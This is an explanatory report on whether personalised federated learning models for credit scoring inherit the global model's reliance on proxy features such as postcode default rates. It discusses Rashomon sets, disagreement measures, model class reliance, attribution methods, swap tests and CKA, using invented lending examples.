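# Whether personalised federated learning models still share the global model's decision logic and proxy features

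## What federated learning, personalisation and proxy features are

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had mobile phones in mind. A keyboard app, for example, could learn from what people type without the text leaving the phone.

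Organisations have since taken an interest in federated learning. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish training across up to ten billion phones from training across a small number of organisations, typically between 2 and 100. Banks might want to detect fraud together, or hospitals might want to build a better diagnostic model, but the law or commercial caution stops them from pooling their records. From here on, "client" means an organisation that takes part in the training and keeps its own data.

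In an invented example, three lenders, A, B and C, want a model that scores loan applicants by their risk of default. A has records of 60,000 past loans, B of 30,000 and C of 10,000. The model's two inputs are the number of payments the applicant has missed and the past default rate of the applicant's district, which the lender looks up by postcode. All three lenders record the same inputs about different people, an arrangement that a European Union briefing (2025) calls horizontal learning.

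### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server sends every lender the current model, which is a list of numbers (its weights), written $w_t$. Each lender then trains that model on its own loans. It takes a small batch of loans, works out which change in the weights would shrink the prediction error on that batch, moves the weights a little way in that direction and goes on to the next batch, often for several passes through its records. Lender *k* ends up with altered weights $w_{t+1}^k$ and sends those back. The loan records stay where they are. The server then takes an average:

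$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of loans at lender *k* and $n$ is the total, so A's weights count for 0.6 of the average, B's for 0.3 and C's for 0.1. The server sends out $w_{t+1}$ and the next round begins. The model produced by the last round is the global model.

Averaging the weights of separately trained models only sometimes produces a usable model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own sample of 600 images. The averaged network performed very badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore starts every client from the same weights in every round. If each lender took one training step over all its loans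 before the server averaged, the result would be identical to one step on the pooled data. With more local steps the match is only approximate, because each lender's copy adapts to its own borrowers before the server averages again.

### Why one model can serve a client badly

The procedure is designed to minimise the average error over all 100,000 loans, whoever made them. A model can have a low average error and still be poor for the 10,000 loans at C. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a phone keyboard, where a single model completing "I live in the state of" will suggest the same state to everyone. A similar problem arises in credit, where borrower populations and default patterns vary substantially between institutions and regions, according to *FSL-BDP* (2026), which develops federated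 models of credit risk.

Some differences between lenders' data are harder for a single model to handle than others. If C's applicants have missed more payments than A's, but applicants with the same two inputs default equally often at both lenders, one model can in principle be right for both. But if a district default rate of 10 per cent indicates high risk at A and none at C, applicants with identical inputs default at different rates, and no single scoring rule based on those two inputs can suit both lenders. Avent and colleagues think some form of personalisation may be essential in such cases. Federated learning also makes the mismatch hard to spot because, as the European Union briefing points out, nobody can check one source of data against another when the data never leave their owners.

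A client can always ignore the federation and train a model on its own data alone. That is its stand-alone model. Mansour and colleagues compare the two options by bounding how far each falls short of the best available model for client *k*. Without constants and a small term for statistical confidence, the bounds are:

$$\text{stand-alone: } \sqrt{\frac{d}{n_k}} \qquad\qquad \text{global: } \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \mathrm{disc}_k$$

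$d$ measures how flexible the model is, and more flexible models need more data. For lender C, the first term of the global bound is about 3.2 times smaller than the stand-alone bound, because the federation has ten times as many loans as C. But the global bound also includes the discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}_k$, which is the largest gap, across all candidate models, between the error on client *k*'s population and the error on the mixture of all clients. Adding more loans of the same mix doesn't shrink this term. Since the mixture weights clients by size, it resembles A far more than C. Both bounds are only upper limits, so they can't guarantee which model will do better. Mansour and colleagues expect the global model to do better in most practical applications, because single clients tend to have little data.

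Personalisation is meant to keep the benefit of the large sample while reducing the harm from the mismatch. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Personalized Federated Learning under Local Supervision*, explain that clients end up with different models in personalised federated learning, whereas in standard federated learning they all end up with the same one. Each client adapts its personalised model from the global model or trains it alongside the global model. It can do this by further training on its own data (fine-tuning), by keeping some layers of the network private or by blending a local model with the global one.

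Avent and colleagues cite evidence that global models with the same structure and performance can differ greatly in how well they personalise, depending on how the server and clients trained them. They also note that nobody had settled whether success means a small improvement for every client or a large one for a few. Both criteria concern how well the models predict, so neither would show whether the predictions rely on inputs such as the postcode.

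### Proxies for an outcome and proxies for a group

A proxy feature is an input that a model uses in place of something unobserved. When someone applies for a loan, the lender can't know whether they will repay, so it uses observable information that tends to go with repayment. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) makes the same point about whole scoring systems: decision-makers rarely have access to the right decision in each case, and wouldn't need a proxy if they did. Both of the lenders' inputs are proxies for default, and there is nothing wrong with that.

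"Proxy" can also mean a feature that stands in for unobserved membership of a protected group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loan data containing nothing about skin colour. The system learns that people from one postcode were likely to default, and the bank turns them down. If that postcode also correlates with racial origin, the bank has harmed people of a certain origin through a criterion that looks neutral. Leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent this, because other columns already carry the information.

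So one postcode can be a proxy in both senses, and there is evidence that the two overlap in practice. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, compared motor insurance premiums across areas of England and Wales with different ethnic make-up. It found large differences in premiums and in risk, which it measured by expected claims costs. The differences in premiums were much smaller after it accounted for individual risk and other characteristics of the area. When an area's ethnic make-up and expected costs vary together, a feature that tracks one will tend to track the other.

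Firms can use postcodes in both ways. The New Daily (2022) reported that Equifax, a credit reporting agency, had started including postcode data in its Australian assessments. One critic called this a "horrible idea" because neighbours' behaviour could then affect an applicant's chance of a loan. Citizens Advice, a British charity, mentions postcodes as a deliberate substitute for ethnicity data that insurers could use to check their own prices for discrimination.

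Whether a feature *can* stand in for a group is one thing, and whether a model *uses* it is another. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, draws this line with two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is mainly about a correlation out in the world. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is about a model. Tschantz treats the correlation as a matter of degree, and warns that an auditor who looks hard enough will find some capacity to reveal race in a great many features. Other definitions are stricter:

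- *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires, in its basic definition, that the proxy predict the protected trait perfectly and that it have a causal effect on the output.
- Prince and Schwarcz, whose view *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) sets out, require that the feature predict the outcome *because of* its link to the protected group. If a factory closure drove up defaults in a district that happens to be home to a minority, they would class the harm as a more general form of indirect discrimination.

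That last disagreement matters a lot to a court, but less when following a feature through federated training, where the question is whether the model uses the feature and how heavily.

### Decision logic

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted a similar idea in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. In this report, decision logic has the narrower, more technical meaning of which inputs a model relies on, in which direction, and how strongly.

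A lender could use either of two simple scoring models, where a higher score means more risk and the lender refuses any applicant who scores above 10. Model M adds 6 points for each missed payment and does not use the applicant's district. Model D adds 1 point for each missed payment and 1 point for each percentage point of the default rate in the applicant's district.

| Applicant | Missed payments | District default rate | Score under M | Score under D |
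|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 12% | 0 | 12 |
| Ben | 2 | 3% | 12 | 5 |

Model M refuses Ben and model D refuses Anna. If Ben and Anna would both default, each model catches one defaulter and misses the other, so the models are equally accurate even though they decide on nearly opposite grounds. This is common enough that researchers have a name, the Rashomon set, for models that perform almost equally well on a task but may decide differently.

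A lender can change who gets a loan by moving the cut-off, without changing how either model calculates its score. If it raises the cut-off from 10 to 15, both models approve both applicants. Their decisions now agree, but each model's logic is the same as before.

To find out whether a model relies on an input, one has to change that input and hold the others fixed. Move Anna on paper to a district with a 3 per cent default rate and her score under M stays at 0, while under D it drops from 12 to 3. Comparing the average scores of people who live in different districts is no substitute. Residents of high-default districts may also have missed more payments, in which case M would give them worse scores without using the district at all. Tschantz puts the distinction in the notation of causal inference. In general,

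$$\Pr[\hat{Y}=y \mid \mathrm{do}(P=p)] \neq \Pr[\hat{Y}=y \mid P=p]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's output and $P$ is the possible proxy. The left side sets the proxy to a value by intervention. The right side merely observes people who have that value, and so lets in everything that goes with it.

### The three lenders' data

Suppose the three lenders have different borrowers. At A, the district default rate predicts default even among applicants who have missed the same number of payments. At B it helps a little, and at C it adds nothing once the lender knows about missed payments. In all three lenders' areas, more people from one ethnic minority live in the high-default districts, so the rate can stand in for ethnic origin whether or not it helps predict default. Suppose also that the global model, to which A contributed the most, puts real weight on this rate, and each lender then personalises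 the model on its own loans.

The question is whether each lender's personalised model still uses the postcode district because the global model did. If A's model uses the district, that is weak evidence of inheritance, since A would probably have learned to use it from its own loans. C is a better test, because a stand-alone model trained on enough of C's own loans would give the district roughly no weight. If C's personalised model gives it weight because the global model did, C has inherited a proxy, and some of its applicants get worse scores because of a pattern that holds among another lender's borrowers.

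## Personalising one model and offering a set of different models

If lender C can inherit a proxy from the global model, so can other clients, and a federation could produce dozens of personalised models that all score people partly by postcode. It could instead train several global models that perform about equally well and let each client pick one. The case for thinking that personalisation offers less choice than this runs as follows:

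1. Each personalised model starts from one global model, or its training ties it to that model.
2. The global model uses a proxy, such as the district default rate.
3. Adapting the model to a client changes how much each input counts, but not which inputs count. (This is the contested step.)
4. So the personalised models all use the proxy.
5. So clients have less choice over how their models decide than they would have if they could pick from a set of different models.

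Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form, but its first two steps have some support. Mansour and colleagues describe personalised models as intermediate between the local model and the global one. Clustered federated learning is a partial exception, because it trains a separate global model for each group of similar clients. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes bias entering the global model through averaging and spreading from there to all the other parties.

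The weak point is the claim that adaptation doesn't change which inputs count. Suppose a model adds $a$ points for each missed payment and $b$ points for each percentage point of the district default rate. Fine-tuning on C's loans changes both numbers, and can reduce $b$ to zero or make it negative. Strictly, the claim is still nearly always true, because $b$ will rarely be exactly zero, but that tells us little about the model's decisions. If $b$ falls from 1 to 0.05, a 12 per cent district default rate adds 0.6 points instead of 12, and with a cut-off of 10 it will hardly ever decide a case. A more useful test is whether the proxy keeps enough weight to change decisions. That may well depend on how much data the client has, how long it trains and which layers it can alter.

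The conclusion about choice also requires the models in the alternative set to differ in the inputs they use, a premise the list leaves out. If they all rely on the district default rate, C gains nothing by choosing among them.

### The nearest published argument

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument that is not about federated learning. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that when decision-makers build systems from the same components, such as training data or a pre-trained model, those systems will tend to fail the same people. They measure this by dividing the rate at which all the models fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two models each fail 10 per cent of people, we would expect 1 per cent of people to be failed by both if the failures were independent. If 3 per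 cent are failed by both, the ratio is 3.

Sharing data generally raised the ratio. The team trained models for different tasks on credit, census and law-school records, using either exactly the same records for each model or different records from the same source. Models trained on the same records mostly had more failures in common, although error rates were almost identical in the two conditions.

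Sharing a model had less predictable effects. In one experiment, the tasks were to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. The team fine-tuned CLIP, a pre-trained image model, fitted a simple classifier on CLIP's unchanged internal features, or trained a network from scratch. The networks trained from scratch had the most failures in common, although the hypothesis implied they would have the fewest. The team guesses that these networks, which had learned only from the celebrity photographs, all picked up the same quirks of that collection.

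The hypothesis held up better among the models that did share CLIP. Models built on its unchanged features had more failures in common than fine-tuned ones. The same was true of text models built on RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. But a method that left 99.92 per cent of RoBERTa's weights unchanged gave about the same ratio as fine-tuning all of them. So the number of weights a client leaves unchanged is a poor guide to how much its model inherits from the shared model.

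*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the hypothesis, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites it as evidence that outcomes can converge even when algorithms share only some components. Both readings are fair for shared data but overstate the evidence for shared models. Shared failures are also weak evidence that models use the same inputs. For example, models M and D would both refuse an applicant with two missed payments in a 12 per cent district, although only D uses the district.

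Researchers also disagree about whether variety is worth having. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) warns that when many decision-makers rely on similar data or models, the same people can face the same errors everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the usual objections to a single shared algorithm either fail or are not decisive. The disagreement is largely about people who are refused repeatedly. Lender C has a simpler reason to want an alternative, because the district default rate doesn't help it predict default, whatever other lenders do.

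### Rashomon sets in federated learning

*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) works out what offering a set of different models would involve. It gives three definitions of a Rashomon set because two models in a federation can perform almost equally well on average but unequally for a particular client. Let $\delta_c(h_1,h_2)$ be the difference in performance, such as accuracy, between models $h_1$ and $h_2$ on client $c$'s data, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference that counts as negligible.

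For the global Rashomon set, the server combines the clients' differences, typically in an average weighted by size, and two models belong together if the result is within the limit:

$$\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n}\,\delta_c(h_1,h_2) \le \epsilon$$

For the t-agreement Rashomon set, the difference has to be within the limit at a share $t$ of the clients or more:

$$\frac{\left|\{c : \delta_c(h_1,h_2) \le \epsilon\}\right|}{\text{number of clients}} \ge t$$

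For individual Rashomon sets, each client keeps its own set and checks only whether $\delta_c(h_1,h_2) \le \epsilon$ on its own data. The clients can share one limit $\epsilon$ or each choose their own.

Heilmann and colleagues illustrate the definitions with three clients, three models and a limit of 0.002:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | |
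| Difference between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Difference between $h_2$ and $h_3$ | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0045 |

Models $h_1$ and $h_2$ belong to the same global set because their average difference, 0.0015, is below the limit of 0.002. The difference at client 3 is 0.003, but the other two clients are within the limit, so the pair also passes under t-agreement for any $t$ up to two thirds. Under the individual definition, client 1 can treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as interchangeable, and client 2 can do so with both pairs. Client 3 can do so with neither pair, which puts it in much the same position as lender C.

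Setting $t$ to 1 would protect client 3, since every client would then have to agree. But the set may be empty, which would suggest that no single model can meet the requirement for every client.

All three definitions filter the same pool of models, which the whole federation trained. Even with an individual set, a client selects a model without altering it. In the lending example, each candidate would have learned mostly from A's loans, so C would be choosing among models whose training had encouraged use of the district default rate.

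### Ambiguity, discrepancy and disagreement

Models in a Rashomon set can still reach different decisions about the same person. Heilmann and colleagues adapt three existing measures of this disagreement to federated learning. Here, $h(x_i)$ is model $h$'s decision about person $x_i$, $h^*$ is a baseline model, $R$ is the Rashomon set and $N$ is the number of people.

Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one model in the set:

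$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{h \in R} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x_i) \neq h^*(x_i)\right]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if one other model replaced the baseline:

$$\gamma = \max_{h \in R} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x_i) \neq h^*(x_i)\right]$$

Disagreement applies to one person at a time. It is twice the probability that two models drawn at random from the set decide differently about that person:

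$$\mu(x_i) = 2\Pr\left[h_1(x_i) \neq h_2(x_i)\right]$$

Suppose a baseline and three alternative models each score ten applicants. The first alternative reverses the baseline's decision on applicants 1 and 2, the second on applicant 3, and the third on applicants 2 and 4. Ambiguity is 0.4, because four of the ten applicants would get a different decision from at least one alternative. Discrepancy is 0.2, because replacing the baseline with any one alternative changes at most two decisions. The four models split evenly on applicant 2, so two models drawn independently differ half the time and disagreement is 1. Disagreement is 0 for applicants 5 to 10.

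A federation has to calculate these figures without pooling its records. Ambiguity is easy to calculate this way because each client can work out its own figure, and the size-weighted average of those figures equals the pooled figure. Disagreement is harder because it produces a value for every person. Clients can avoid sending those values to the server by sorting them into ranges and reporting the count in each range with random noise added.

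Heilmann and colleagues calculate discrepancy by multiplying each client's discrepancy by its share of the data and taking the largest result. This can be much lower than the discrepancy across the pooled data. If a model changes 4 per cent of decisions at each of 20 clients with equal amounts of data, it changes 4 per cent overall, but the formula gives 0.2 per cent (4 per cent divided by 20).

### The experiment with 400 retrained models

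The team tried the definitions on three datasets: a Dutch census, used to predict occupational status; ACS Income, United States survey data used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000; and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each configuration, they retrained 400 federated models, varying the random starting weights, the number of training rounds and the number of clients in each round. The main runs had 20 clients with deliberately dissimilar data. The census and income models had one layer, and the digit model had two.

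They then built Rashomon sets around a baseline model, varying the maximum allowed accuracy difference from 0 to 0.04. On the census and income data, the global definition admitted more models than t-agreement did, and those models disagreed more with one another. With $t$ at 0.9, no income models qualified at any limit. They also examined ten clients individually, and the clients' figures often fell outside the range for the global and t-agreement sets. A federation-wide figure can therefore misstate how much the choice of model matters at a given client.

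Discrepancy was much higher when the team pooled the test data than when they kept it federated. They suggest that the federated definitions make decisions less volatile. But if they used the formula as printed, at least part of the gap comes from the arithmetic, for the reason given above.

Next they took 50 models from the global Rashomon set for each of the census and income tasks and compared their accuracy and demographic disparity at each client. Demographic disparity is a measure of unfairness, here the largest difference between the sexes in how often a model gives a particular prediction. The disparities varied a lot between clients and often differed from the federation-wide figure. In the census data, a client would usually lose little accuracy by picking the model with the smallest disparity, but at one client the fairest model was also the least accurate. The trade-off was sharper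 for two of the five clients shown for the income data.

A set of models can offer clients a useful choice on fairness, at least in some cases, but this doesn't show that it offers a better choice than personalisation. Heilmann and colleagues treat personalisation as an optimisation problem, that of producing a model that performs well on each client's data. They treat multiplicity as a diagnostic question about how much comparably good models disagree, and about whom. They see the two as complementary, and a client could pick a model from the set and then fine-tune it. They tested no personalised models and leave the effect of personalisation on multiplicity to future work, so their study doesn't provide the comparison that the argument in steps needs.

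### Whether equally good models use different inputs

Ambiguity, discrepancy and disagreement all compare models' decisions, but models can disagree about many people while relying on the same features. Suppose model E adds 2 points for each missed payment and 0.9 points for each percentage point of the district default rate, with the same cut-off of 10 as model D. An applicant with no missed payments in an 11 per cent district scores 11 under D and 9.9 under E, so only D refuses. An applicant with two missed payments in an 8 per cent district scores 10 under D and 11.2 under E, so only E refuses. Both models still rely heavily on the district default rate, and both refuse Anna, who has never missed a payment.

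The 400 retrained models may differ in this limited way. A single-layer classifier applies one set of weights to its inputs, and the usual training objective has a single minimum that training approaches from any random start. The census and income models would then differ mainly because training stopped at different points or drew on different clients. The team did not report which inputs the models used, so this is a guess.

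Larger networks can differ more from one another, but they don't necessarily do so. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data in which every feature was enough to predict the label perfectly, though some features were simpler than others. The networks relied on the simplest one alone. In one case, with 249 complex features and one simple one, scrambling all the complex features did not reduce accuracy, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. Networks trained on data without the simple feature learned to use the complex ones and again classified everything correctly. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) adds that changing the architecture, the training settings or the random start made no difference to this reliance on simple features. To get models that used other patterns, the researchers had to explicitly train a collection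 of models to differ from one another.

Credit data don't contain several perfect predictors, so the effect there may be much weaker. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) gives some evidence of real variety, comparing how the ten best models on each of 81 datasets rank the input features by importance. The rankings varied by a modest 10 per cent or so on average, but the ranks of some features differed widely. In one dataset, a feature came first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another, although the models were almost equally accurate.

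#### Model class reliance

What C needs to know is whether any good model can do without the proxy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, provide a measure that answers this. They start with a single model $f$ and compare its ordinary error with its error after the values of one input have been swapped between people, so that the input no longer carries any information about the outcome:

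$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected error with the input swapped}}{\text{expected error without swapping}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the input for its accuracy, and a value of 2 means that its error doubles without the information. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio across the whole Rashomon set:

$$\left[\min_{f \in R} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in R} MR(f)\right]$$

If the lower end of the range is above 1, every good model of that type relies on the input. If it is 1, at least one equally good model does not rely on it. In the lending example, the range for the district default rate might start above 1 on A's borrowers but at 1 on C's. C could then drop the proxy without losing accuracy, but A might not be able to.

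The range can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. Fisher and colleagues point out that models may then predict well by relying on either input, which makes the range for each one wide. If the lenders also recorded each applicant's nearest branch, a good model could use that instead of the district default rate, so the range for the rate alone would start at 1. The range for the two inputs together might still start well above 1. The measure can take a group of inputs at once, which is the safer way to use it for a postcode proxy.

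Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they fitted their own models to the violence risk scores it had given defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted a model as good if its error was no more than about 10 per cent above a reference model's. Scrambling race and sex together multiplied a good model's error by between 1.00 and 1.56, depending on the model, so a model could reproduce the scores nearly as well without either input. Scrambling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony together multiplied the error by between 1.77 and 3.61, so every good model relied on that group.

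The second group may contain a proxy for race. Fisher and colleagues note that prior misdemeanour convictions may be one, because arrest rates differ between racial groups for reasons other than offending. A model can therefore score 1.00 on race and still depend on an input that carries information about race.

They could compute the range for linear models and one family of more flexible models, but computing it for neural networks remained an open problem. The usual substitute is to train many networks and see how they vary. This can miss the model a client wants. For example, 400 trained networks may all use the district default rate even though an equally good network exists that doesn't.

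#### Allocation multiplicity

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, tested how much variety such samples contain. Their subject is the allocation of scarce places. Allocation multiplicity means that several different selections of people would turn out equally well. With ten candidates, six of them qualified, and five places, a selection of four qualified people and one unqualified person can happen in

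$$\binom{6}{4}\binom{4}{1} = 60$$

ways. The team compared the full range of equally useful selections with those that equally accurate models actually produce.

They used a partly synthetic version of an American hospital's records to simulate admission to a care programme with too few places, with 1,000 candidates in each simulation. The models predicted who would have at least a given number of chronic illnesses in the following year, and the programme took the patients with the highest predictions. They generated equally good models in four ways. Consistency is the probability that a patient gets the same outcome under two selections drawn at random. These are the results when 32 per cent of patients qualified and there were places for 25 per cent.

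| How the models differed | Models | Distinct selections | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different subsets of the inputs | 1,674 | 502 | 95% |
| Resampled training data | 997 | 997 | 97% |
| Training data in a different order | 959 | 75 | 99% |
| Altered weights in a trained model | 999 | 54 | 99% |
| All equally useful selections, for comparison | | | 80% |

Across the main settings, consistency was about 95 per cent for the models and about 75 per cent for all equally useful selections. Depending on the method, 10 to 30 per cent of qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models. The models did not use race as an input, but all the equally good models gave Black patients systematically lower predictions than equally sick white patients. Jain and colleagues attribute such patterns to biases in the features and training data. If they are right, retraining on the same data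 won't remove a proxy for race, because the models will learn it again.

The comparison with all equally useful selections is demanding because it relies on hindsight about who was qualified, which no hospital or lender has when it decides. Lenders also don't usually have a fixed number of loans to give, so the percentages may not carry over to credit.

Disagreement between decisions does not prove that the decision logic differs. The team also used a single model to give three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions, then allocated the remaining places by weighted lottery among the patients next in line. This produced 1,000 distinct selections, more than any of the four methods did.

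Some ways of generating models give a client more choice than others. Reordering the training data, which Jain and colleagues use as a low-compute stand-in for new random starts, gave few distinct selections. Heilmann and colleagues' retraining also relied partly on new random starts, but they varied the number of clients and rounds as well. Changing the inputs or the data gave far more variety. So a federation that wants to offer lenders an alternative to the district default rate would probably do better to train one global model with the rate and one without it than to repeat the same training 400 times. C could then personalise the model without the rate, and would inherit no such proxy unless another input carried the same information.

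## How to tell whether two models decide in the same way

To find out whether its personalised model has inherited the global model's reliance on the district default rate, lender C has to compare the two models. It can compare their decisions, the importance assigned to each input when the models are explained, how the scores change when one input changes, or the features the models compute internally. These tests can give different answers about the same pair of models.

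### Agreement of decisions

The simplest test is to run both models on the same applicants and count how often they make the same decision. The disagreement measures that Heilmann and colleagues adapt all build on this count. The test is unreliable when inputs are correlated in the population, as missed payments and living in a high-default district often are.

Suppose one lender uses model M from the earlier example, which scores missed payments alone, and another uses model D, which relies mainly on the district default rate. The cut-off is still 10, and they try their models on the same 1,000 local applicants:

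| Applicants | Missed payments | District default rate | Model M | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0 | 3% | 0, approve | 3, approve |
| 100 | 2 | 12% | 12, refuse | 14, refuse |
| 1 (Anna) | 0 | 12% | 0, approve | 12, refuse |

Two models can agree on almost every applicant and still decide in different ways. Suppose two lenders' models agree on 99.9 per cent of applicants and differ only on Anna, who has a clean record but lives in a high-default district. An auditor could easily take them for near copies, but they would disagree often if one of the lenders expanded into a town full of people like Anna. Low agreement can also mislead, because a difference in cut-offs alone can produce it.

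### Feature attributions

An attribution method divides a model's score for one person among the inputs. A common one is integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the person, $x$, with a baseline, $x'$, such as an applicant with no missed payments from a 3 per cent district. For input $i$ and a model with output $F$, the attribution is:

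$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The inputs all change in proportion from their baseline values to the applicant's. The attribution for input $i$ is the average slope of the score with respect to that input along this path, multiplied by the total change in the input. The attributions for all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

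For an applicant with two missed payments in a 12 per cent district, model M's attributions are 12 points for missed payments and 0 for the district, while model D's are 2 and 9. Attributions can therefore distinguish the models even when both refuse the applicant.

But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline applicant also lives in a 12 per cent district, model D's attribution to the district is zero, because that input never changes along the path. The result also depends on the method. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and the first is 1 and the second 3 for the person, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input. Shapley values, which average over every order in which the inputs could change, assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these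 answers somewhat subjective. Two lenders can therefore compare attributions only if they use the same method and the same baseline.

Complex models pose a more serious problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether attributions reveal how a model's output responds when an input moves slightly from a person's actual value. They proved that for moderately complex models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule based on integrated gradients or SHAP (a popular tool built on Shapley values) can be guaranteed to beat random guessing at this task. The result does not apply to linear models such as M and D.

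A feature can have an attribution of zero even when the model uses it. For example, a network might add 5 points for a district default rate of 3 per cent, 14 points for 8 per cent and 5 points for 12 per cent, whatever the other inputs are. If the applicant lives in a 12 per cent district and the baseline is a 3 per cent district, the district's attribution is 5 minus 5, or zero. But moving the applicant to an 8 per cent district would add 9 points.

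The proof covers the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard tabular and image datasets, training ten networks on each. To find out how a network actually responded to an input, they made 20 copies of a case with only that input changed, by up to 10 per cent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Cruder methods such as the plain gradient could do better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

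### The swap test

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly instead, as they did to establish the truth in their own experiments. For a credit model, this means a postcode swap, like Anna's earlier move on paper. The lender changes only the district default rate, from $r$ to $r'$, and records the change in score:

$$\Delta = f(\text{other inputs},\, r') - f(\text{other inputs},\, r)$$

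In the swap test, each of the same 1,000 applicants moves on paper from a 3 per cent district to a 12 per cent one, or the reverse. Model M's scores stay the same, but Model D's all change by 9 points, reversing all 1,000 of its decisions. This is about as large a difference as there could be between two models that agree 99.9 per cent of the time.

Integrated gradients becomes a swap test if the baseline is the same applicant in a different district. Only the district then differs, so its attribution equals the whole change in score. The census study in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* comes close to this. It uses the opposite sex as the baseline for sex, but average values for most other inputs.

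Swapping people only between 3 and 12 per cent districts would miss the network that penalises 8 per cent districts, so the lender should try several values. If another input carries the same information, as the nearest branch might, the lender needs to change both together. It should also record scores as well as decisions, because a swap may change a score too little to cross the cut-off. If two models score on different scales, the lender can compare the swap's effect in each model with the effect of one more missed payment.

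The hardest problem is that swaps create applicants unlike any real ones. None of the 1,000 applicants has two missed payments and lives in a 3 per cent district, but the test invents 100 who do. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a network's score for an altered image may change simply because the image is unlike anything in its training data. They are less worried about this for linear and logistic models, which are common in credit scoring. For a neural network, the swap results are most trustworthy where at least a few real applicants resemble the invented ones.

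### Similarity of internal features

A neural network turns its inputs into internal features, and its last layer (the head) turns those features into a decision. The layers before the head are the body. Researchers often compare two bodies with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same people through both networks and record the internal features in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per person and each column shifted to average zero. Then:

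$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, CKA asks whether pairs of people who look alike to one network also look alike to the other. It runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match.

A CKA score alone can't prove whether two models decide in the same way. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, merely because one of them duplicates some internal features. Models that decide differently can also get a high score. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains that CKA gives more weight to the directions in which the internal features vary most. A proxy that accounts for little of that variation could therefore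 determine many loan decisions and barely affect the score. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that small samples can also inflate CKA when there are many internal features.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested whether such measures can tell apart models that rely on different features. They planted artificial shortcuts in training data, varied how reliably the shortcuts predicted the correct label, and trained five models at each level of reliability. A good measure should rate models from the same level as more similar than models from different levels. In the examples they highlight, CKA separated the levels perfectly (a score of 1.00) for one network trained on graphs and one trained on images. For BERT, a language model, CKA scored 0.38, and the best of the 24 measures scored only 0.64. The benchmark has no tabular data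 like a lender's, so it is hard to say how well CKA would work on a credit model.

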